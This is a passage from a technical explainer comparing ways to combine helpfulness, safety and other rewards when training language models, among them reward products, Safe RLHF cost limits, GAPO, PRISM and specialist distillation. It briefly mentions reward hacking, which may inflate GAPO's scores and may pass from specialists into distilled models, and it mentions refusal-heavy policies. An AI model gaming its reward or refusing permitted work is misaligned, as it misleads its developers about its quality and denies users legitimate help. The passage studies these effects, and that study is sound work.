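Lu and Jiang's method, COVER, tracks the covariance between each sub-reward and the advantages that training uses. When the moving average of this covariance drops below a target the developer sets, COVER raises that sub-reward's weight in proportion to the shortfall. It never lowers a weight, but raising one reduces the others' shares of the total.

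On mathematics with the Qwen2.5 base model, accuracy targets of 0.15 or less made little difference. With a target of 0.4, final accuracy was 43.5%, compared with 35.8% under fixed equal weights, and accuracy fell 10.1 points from its peak instead of 14.9. Answers averaged 189 tokens instead of 116.

By the end of that run, accuracy had 74% of the total weight. A run with accuracy fixed at that weight would show whether the gain came from adjusting the weights or from putting more weight on accuracy. Lu and Jiang compared adjusted and fixed weights on instruction following. COVER satisfied 71.4% of the constraints in the prompts, versus 67.6% when they fixed the weights at COVER's averages. But the fixed weights did better on helpfulness, so the comparison doesn't clearly favour COVER.

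COVER worked best when a score declined slowly. In a coding task, it reduced the fall in the pass rate from 14.1 points to 9.0, though the answers were again less concise. It didn't prevent a rapid decline in the summaries, whose coverage of the reference text fell by nearly half within ten steps. By then, the weight on coverage had risen only from 33% to 35% of the total.

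## What can replace a fixed weighted sum?

In a weighted sum, a high score on one quality can make up for a low score on another. Effective but dangerous advice on removing a wasps' nest can therefore score as high as safe advice. Researchers have tried four main alternatives: multiplying the scores, setting a limit on one of them, adjusting the weights during training, and training several policies and then combining them.

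### Multiplying the scores

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a product of two scores. Earlier models such as o3 had learned to comply or refuse depending on what the user seemed to intend. This worked badly for *dual-use* requests, which could have a harmless or a harmful purpose. For example, o3 refused a suspiciously worded request for details on igniting a firework compound from a distance, but fully answered when the same request was worded neutrally.

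The new reward depends on the answer and not on the user's apparent intent:

r = h · s

Here h is helpfulness and s is safety, both scored from 0 to 1. Severe violations of OpenAI's content policy score 0 for safety, and borderline ones score between 0 and 1. The table applies the product to the three answers about the wasps' nest, with β at 0.2 and equal starting probabilities.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Equal-weight sum | Product | Best policy, sum | Best policy, product |
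| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: effective but dangerous | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 38% | 24% |
| B: vague, some precautions | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 23% | 53% |
| C: call a professional | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 38% | 24% |

With the product, B moves from last place to first. Average helpfulness and average safety each fall from 0.467 before training to 0.447, but the share of dangerous answers also falls, from 33% to 24%. The weighted sum raised all three. The product suits cases where each answer has to be acceptable on its own.

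In practice, GPT-5's training would probably favour a version of C that also explains the danger and how to find a professional. OpenAI's helpfulness score includes indirect help, such as explaining a refusal and suggesting safe alternatives, so this version might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a product of 0.6.

The product h · s has no explicit weights, but it still determines how much a gain in one score counts relative to a gain in the other. An extra point of safety adds h to the product, and an extra point of helpfulness adds s, so raising the lower score increases the product more. A developer who wanted safety to count for more could use h · s², but the exponent would then be a weight on the logarithm of the safety score.

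The product also requires scores with a meaningful zero. Adding 1 to every score changes the three products to 2, 1.96 and 2, which puts A and C ahead again. Reward models trained only on comparisons have an arbitrary zero, so multiplying their scores makes little sense. Units matter less than in a weighted sum, because doubling every safety score doubles every product and leaves the ranking unchanged.

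Learning can stall when either score is near zero. If every answer in a group is a severe violation, all the rewards are 0 and GRPO has no signal to train on, even if some violations are worse than others. If every answer has a helpfulness of 0.05, raising safety from 0.2 to 0.9 adds only 0.035 to the reward. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would magnify that difference and any noise. OpenAI's supervised fine-tuning should make such groups less common, because it first teaches the model to choose between a direct answer, general guidance without operational detail, and a refusal with alternatives.

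Another weakness is that A and C tie at 0, so dangerous instructions get the same reward as a useless refusal. *SafeSearch* (2025), a method for training search agents, gives unsafe answers a fixed negative reward and safe ones a reward that depends on their helpfulness. It also rewards safe search queries and penalises unsafe ones.

### Results of safe-completion training

Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 and GPT-5, which differ in many other ways too. Human reviewers judged answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour without seeing OpenAI's policy.

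| Pair | Answers rated safe, refusal training | Answers rated safe, safe completions | More helpful, refusal training | More helpful, safe completions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Controlled | 87% | 90% | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5 | 85% | 90% | 32% | 56% |

A language model also graded answers to about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. In the controlled pair, safe-completion training made answers to dual-use prompts safer and left safety about the same on other prompts. Among safe answers to malicious prompts, helpfulness rose by more than 1 point on a four-point scale. Part of that gain comes from the scale, because a plain refusal gets the lowest score and the new training rewards the model for adding alternatives.

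The remaining failures were also less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

These results support the method as a whole, but they don't isolate the effect of the product. The controlled comparison also changed the fine-tuning data, and the refusal-trained model's reward depended on whether it refused correctly, not on a weighted sum.

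Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, compared sums and products more directly, as baselines for their own method, and neither was consistently better. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and rewards for helpfulness and safety, the average scores differed by at most 0.01 on three sets of prompts. For tool use, the product raised correct formatting from 64.4% to 88.2%. On science questions, it did better than the sum with one model and worse with two.

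### Setting a limit on harm

A developer may find it easier to decide how much harm is acceptable than how many points of helpfulness one point of safety is worth. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) bases a training method on this idea, with a reward model for helpfulness and a separate *cost model* for harm. The cost model learns from comparisons and from labels that mark each answer as safe or unsafe, so harmful answers should have a positive cost and harmless ones a negative cost.

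The objective is to

maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ t

where R is the reward for helpfulness, C the cost and t the limit. To solve this, Dai and colleagues train the policy on R − λC. The number λ is a *Lagrange multiplier*, which acts as a weight on the cost. It rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls while it is below:

ln λ_new = ln λ + α · λ · (average cost − t)

If λ is 1, the step size α is 0.04 and the average cost is 2 above the limit, the next λ is about 1.08. If the average cost were 2 below the limit, λ would fall to 0.92. The method also divides the combined reward by 1 + λ, so the two weights always sum to 1, and it holds the strength of the KL penalty constant. Raising λ from 1 to 4 therefore lowers the weight on helpfulness from 0.5 to 0.2 and raises the weight on cost from 0.5 to 0.8.

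Once λ settles, the policy is maximising a weighted sum again. In the wasps' nest example, suppose the developer requires an average safety of 0.6 and sets the weight on helpfulness to 1 and β to 0.2. If the starting policy is equally likely to write each of the three answers, the weight on safety has to be about 1.11. If it writes A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%, the weight has to be about 1.47. The method finds the weight in either case, so the developer only has to choose the limit.

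In both cases, though, the final policy still writes A about 31% of the time, because the limit applies only to the average cost. Dai and colleagues originally wanted every answer to be harmless, but reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so they limited the average instead. If the limit is −3, nine answers with a cost of −5 and one with a cost of 15 would satisfy it. A limit on the share of dangerous answers would be closer to the original aim.

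Dai and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca-7B in three rounds, with limits of 0, −3 and −3. According to human labellers, the share of harmful answers fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human ratings of helpfulness also rose. From the second round on, they added prompts that had successfully attacked earlier versions, so some of the improvement came from the new data.

Safe RLHF also compares its first round with training under seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. GPT-4's judgements favoured the first round over all seven. Since the best policy under a cost limit is also the best policy for some fixed weight, the advantage must come from finding a better weight than those seven, or from changing the weight during training. A run with the weight fixed at λ's final value would help to show which.

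A later test suggests that Safe RLHF's results depend on the cost limit. In *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied the method to a fine-tuned Mistral-7B model. Before training, the model's average cost was −1.78, which already satisfied a limit of 0, yet 31% of its answers were harmful. Training made the model more helpful, but 32% of its answers were still harmful. Li and colleagues suspect that λ fell quickly because the model was already close to meeting the limit. A stricter limit might have kept λ from falling so quickly.

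### Later versions of the constraint

*Safety as a Budget* (2026) identified two further problems with combining a limit and GRPO in vision-language models. One is bias in the cost model. If 3% of answers are harmful and the limit is 5%, but the cost model estimates that 8% are harmful, the multiplier keeps rising even though the policy meets the limit.

The other problem is that GRPO's normalisation can cancel the multiplier, just as it cancelled the weight on clarity when every solution was correct. If all the answers in a group are equally helpful, a multiplier of 10 gives the same advantages as a multiplier of 1. *Safety as a Budget* proposes calibrating the cost model on a few hundred labelled answers and keeping the multiplier in the advantage. This reduced the rate of harmful answers on held-out prompts to 4.8%, from 8.9% with standard GRPO.

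*SafeDojo* (2026), on training robots, also normalises the reward and the cost separately before combining them, much as GDPO does.

Other successors change how they enforce the limit:

- *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty in place of a changing multiplier.
- *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a safety test after training, using an upper confidence bound on the cost. If the measured cost is −0.1 with a margin of error of 0.3, the upper bound is 0.2, so the model fails a limit of 0.
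- *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) aims to keep the policy safe throughout training, including the altered versions that the method runs to collect feedback.

### Changing the weights during training

Other methods adjust the weights without a limit to meet. Lu and colleagues, who argued that fixed weights can't reach some good trade-offs, proposed two such methods in September 2025 under the name *dynamic reward weighting*.

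One method measures whether the latest checkpoint has reached a new trade-off. It evaluates each checkpoint on validation data and calculates the *hypervolume*, the area or volume of score combinations that at least one checkpoint matches or beats. Suppose the only earlier checkpoint scores 0.5 on each of two qualities, which covers an area of 0.25. A new one that scores 0.6 and 0.4 adds 0.04. The method then multiplies every reward in the next step by

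0.5 + 1.5 · tanh(added hypervolume)

which is 0.56 here, and 0.5 if a checkpoint adds nothing.

This method multiplies all the rewards by the same number, so their relative weights stay as the developer set them. The effect is more like changing the learning rate, and standard GRPO cancels that effect completely when it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. In the GRPO experiments, results with and without the method still differed by up to 1.8 points in accuracy and 82 tokens in length. Those differences are noise unless the researchers' version of GRPO leaves out the division.

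The other method does change the relative weights. It calculates a separate gradient gᵢ for each reward, pointing in the direction that raises that reward, and then the *influence* of each reward:

Iᵢ = gᵢ · (g₁ + … + gₖ)

The method multiplies each weight by exp(ηIᵢ/μ), where η is a step size and μ limits how fast the weights change. It then rescales the weights to sum to 1.

Suppose a model has two parameters, and the gradients are (3, 0) for helpfulness and (−1, 1) for safety. The influences are 6 and −1. With η/μ at 0.1, the weights change from 0.5 each to 0.67 for helpfulness and 0.33 for safety. Under equal weights, a small step would raise helpfulness by 3 units and lower safety by 0.5. Under the new weights, it would raise helpfulness by 5.0 and lower safety by 1.3, so the total would rise faster but safety would fall more.

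Lu and colleagues choose the weights to raise the *unweighted* sum of the rewards as much as possible in the next step. A developer who uses their method without stating preferences therefore still values one point of each reward equally. The policy may not reach the best point for that sum either, because each update follows the current weights. If the weights are still unequal when training converges, the policy stops where the gradients balance under those weights.

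In Lu and colleagues' mathematics experiments, the weight on brevity fell to about 0.2, and most of the weight it lost shifted to accuracy. With GRPO, the method averaged 83.6% accuracy, 650 tokens and 98.0% clarity over its best checkpoints, compared with 83.0%, 861 tokens and 96.0% for fixed equal weights. With REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm, its accuracy was 80.2%, compared with at most 76.4% for fixed weights.

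The GRPO gain may come partly from the training settings. With a constant learning rate, the fixed weights that put 0.25 on accuracy nearly matched that result, at 83.7%, 650 tokens and 97.0%. Lu and colleagues also report limited gains with two other models, where shorter answers were consistently less accurate.

### Looking for a step that improves every reward

Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization (GAPO), which Li and colleagues published in July 2025, also measures a gradient for each reward, but it looks for an update that raises all of them. It builds on the multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) of 2012, which chooses non-negative weights aᵢ that sum to 1 and minimise

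‖a₁g₁ + … + aₖgₖ‖²

If a small step can improve every reward, MGDA's weighted combination of the gradients gives such a step. MGDA raises all the rewards at the same rate, which can hold back a reward that has more room to improve. GAPO therefore divides each gradient by its length, or by the square of its length, before choosing the weights.

Dividing the gradients (3, 0) and (−1, 1) by their lengths gives (1, 0) and (−0.71, 0.71). The best weights for two gradients of equal length are always 0.5 and 0.5, so the step is (0.15, 0.35). This step raises helpfulness by 0.44 units and safety by 0.21, whereas Lu and colleagues' method would have lowered safety.

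GAPO stops when no small step can improve every reward at once. Many policies meet that condition, so the final policy depends on the starting policy and the path training takes. For example, a policy that refuses nearly everything might qualify, because making it more helpful could make it slightly less safe.

Li and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. The table gives results on about 8,200 test prompts, with harmlessness defined as the negative of the cost.

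| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Harmless answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69.2% |
| Helpfulness reward only | 9.52 | −11.77 | 38.9% |
| Harmlessness reward only | −7.21 | 13.05 | 99.5% |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 | 68.4% |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 | 79.6% |
| GAPO | 7.48 | 7.92 | 83.8% |

GAPO scored higher than MGDA and Safe RLHF on both helpfulness and harmlessness. The same models produced the training rewards and these scores, so some of the gains could come from reward hacking. GPT-4o also rated GAPO above Safe RLHF on separate prompts, though with only 129 prompts for helpfulness and 83 for harmlessness.

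A version called P-GAPO lets the developer choose a trade-off by giving each normalised gradient a preference weight. It generally did better than a weighted sum of rewards when the preferences were 0.4 and 0.6, and slightly worse when they were 0.2 and 0.8.

P-GAPO's weights control how fast each reward improves, but don't determine the final balance between them. Suppose the two gradients point in opposite directions, so that improving helpfulness reduces safety. With preferences of 0.6 for helpfulness and 0.4 for safety, the normalised gradients leave a net step of 0.2 towards helpfulness, however little helpfulness improves and however much safety falls. With exact gradients, training would keep moving in this direction until helpfulness stopped improving. The trade-off therefore depends on when the developer stops training.

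### Combining policies instead of rewards

A developer can also train one policy for each reward and combine the policies afterwards. *Rewarded soups*, a method from 2023, averages their parameters:

θ = w₁θ₁ + … + wₖθₖ

where θᵢ is the full set of parameters of the policy trained on reward i. Two training runs are enough to try any number of trade-offs between two rewards. But Li and colleagues found that every trade-off from averaging their helpfulness-only and harmlessness-only models was worse than one available from P-GAPO or from training on a weighted sum.

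*A Fisher-Geometric View of Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) suggests a possible reason. Each policy has an *implicit reward*, the reward for which it would be the best policy. To a first approximation, combining parameters adds these implicit rewards, so averaging should behave like a weighted sum if the policies stay close to their starting model. The two policies in Li and colleagues' test had moved far in opposite directions. One usually gave harmful answers, and the other refused most prompts.

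Liang and colleagues combine next-token predictions instead. Their method, PRISM, trains a *positive policy* for each reward and one *negative policy* that learns to write answers that fail on at least one reward. The combined policy is

π(y) ∝ π₁(y)^α₁ · … · πₖ(y)^αₖ / π₋(y)^γ

where π₋ is the negative policy and the α's minus γ equal 1. In practice, PRISM adds and subtracts the policies' scores for each next token. This only approximates the formula for whole answers, because the probabilities have to sum to 1 again at every token.

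Despite the paper's title, this method is mathematically close to mixing rewards. Liang and colleagues derive the formula as the best policy for a sum of rewards, weighted by the α's, minus γ times a penalty for failing on any of them. Without the negative policy, the formula reduces to the weighted product of single-reward policies that Shi and colleagues used.

The penalty does change the ranking if γ is large enough. Suppose the penalty is 1 minus the lower of an answer's two scores, so it is 1 for A and C and 0.6 for B. With β at 0.2 and equal α's, a γ of 0.5 raises B's probability from 23% to 39% and makes it the most likely answer. A γ of 0.05, which Liang and colleagues used when they tested different trade-offs, raises B's probability only to 25%.

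PRISM had the highest published overall score on science questions with all three models tested. Its lead over the best baseline was 17.8 points with a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and 0.6 points with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The paper reports an 8.0-point lead with a smaller Qwen2.5 model, but one of the averages used to calculate it doesn't match its components. Correcting that average reduces the lead to about 2.6 points.

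Much of PRISM's largest gain came from formatting. On GPQA, the DeepSeek model used the right format 81.3% of the time with PRISM, compared with 27.7% for the best baseline, while its accuracy was 33.0%, compared with 30.8%. On helpfulness and safety, PRISM's average score was 0.04 to 0.15 points higher than the best baseline's.

PRISM's policies all use the same language model, with a different set of trainable vectors added to the input of each. Training any positive policy updates the shared model, so gradients can still conflict. When Liang and colleagues replaced the separate positive policies with a single one, tool-use accuracy fell from 36.2% to 34.4% on one measure and from 53.5% to 52.6% on another. Generating text also takes more computation, since three rewards require four sets of predictions for every token.

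### Distilling specialists into one model

DeepSeek-V4 avoids that extra cost by training a single model to imitate the specialists. DeepSeek used more than ten of them, for areas such as mathematics, coding and following instructions. The final model writes answers, the specialists give their own next-token probabilities for the same text, and training reduces

w₁ · KL(π ‖ E₁) + … + wₙ · KL(π ‖ Eₙ)

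where π is the final model, Eᵢ a specialist and wᵢ its weight. DeepSeek compares probabilities for the whole vocabulary at each position, because using only the token that the model happened to write gave noisier gradients and often made training unstable.

*Distill What You Trust* (2026) shows that a weighted sum like this equals a single KL divergence from a weighted geometric mean of the specialists, plus a constant. For example, if only two tokens are possible and two equally weighted specialists give the first token probabilities of 90% and 50%, the target, which is the normalized mean, gives it 75%.

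The weights wᵢ here set how closely the model imitates each specialist, but they are still related to reward weights. If every specialist started from the same model and is the best policy for its own reward rᵢ under a KL penalty of strength βᵢ, the target is also the best policy for a sum of the rewards with weights proportional to wᵢ/βᵢ. Halving βᵢ for one specialist would then double the weight of its reward relative to the others, even if wᵢ stayed the same.

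DeepSeek says the weights usually reflect each specialist's importance, and that the model learns from whichever specialist is relevant to the task. The formula doesn't include this selection, but two other technical reports describe it explicitly. In *Motif 3* (2026), each training example goes to one of seven specialists. In *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), each generated answer goes to one of two specialists, either the one for reasoning and agentic tasks or the one for helpfulness, safety and conversation.

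With this kind of routing, a specialist's effective weight is its share of the training examples. No two specialists train the model on the same answer, so conflicts between rewards have to be settled before distillation. In Beam's case, the balance between helpfulness and safety depends on how the developers trained the second specialist, where the choice between a sum, a product and a limit comes up again. If a dangerous request looks like an ordinary coding task, routing may also lead the model to learn its response from a specialist with little safety training.

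DeepSeek says distillation avoids the performance loss that often comes from averaging parameters or from reinforcement learning on mixed tasks, but its report doesn't include a direct comparison. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites work in which averaging parameters recovered most of the gains from distillation. The distilled model can also inherit reward hacking from its specialists. Motif 3's developers turn off the automatic checks during distillation, so nothing in that stage would penalise bad behaviour that a specialist has learned.

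### What the developer still has to choose

None of these methods removes the need to decide how much each quality matters. The table shows where that decision goes.

| Approach | What the policy is optimising | What the developer must still choose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed weighted sum | The weighted average of the scores | Weights and units |
| Product | The average of the product for each answer | The zero point of each score, and any exponents |
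| Limit on cost | Helpfulness, while average cost stays within the limit | The limit, and how to measure cost |
| Dynamic reward weighting, by gradients | Approximately the unweighted sum | Units, and how fast the weights change |
| GAPO | No fixed target | The starting policy and when to stop |
| Rewarded soups | Approximately a weighted sum, near the starting model | Each policy's share of the average |
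| PRISM | A weighted sum minus a penalty for any failure | The exponents, which can change after training |
| Distillation from specialists | Similarity to the specialists | Each specialist's reward, and its weight or share of examples |
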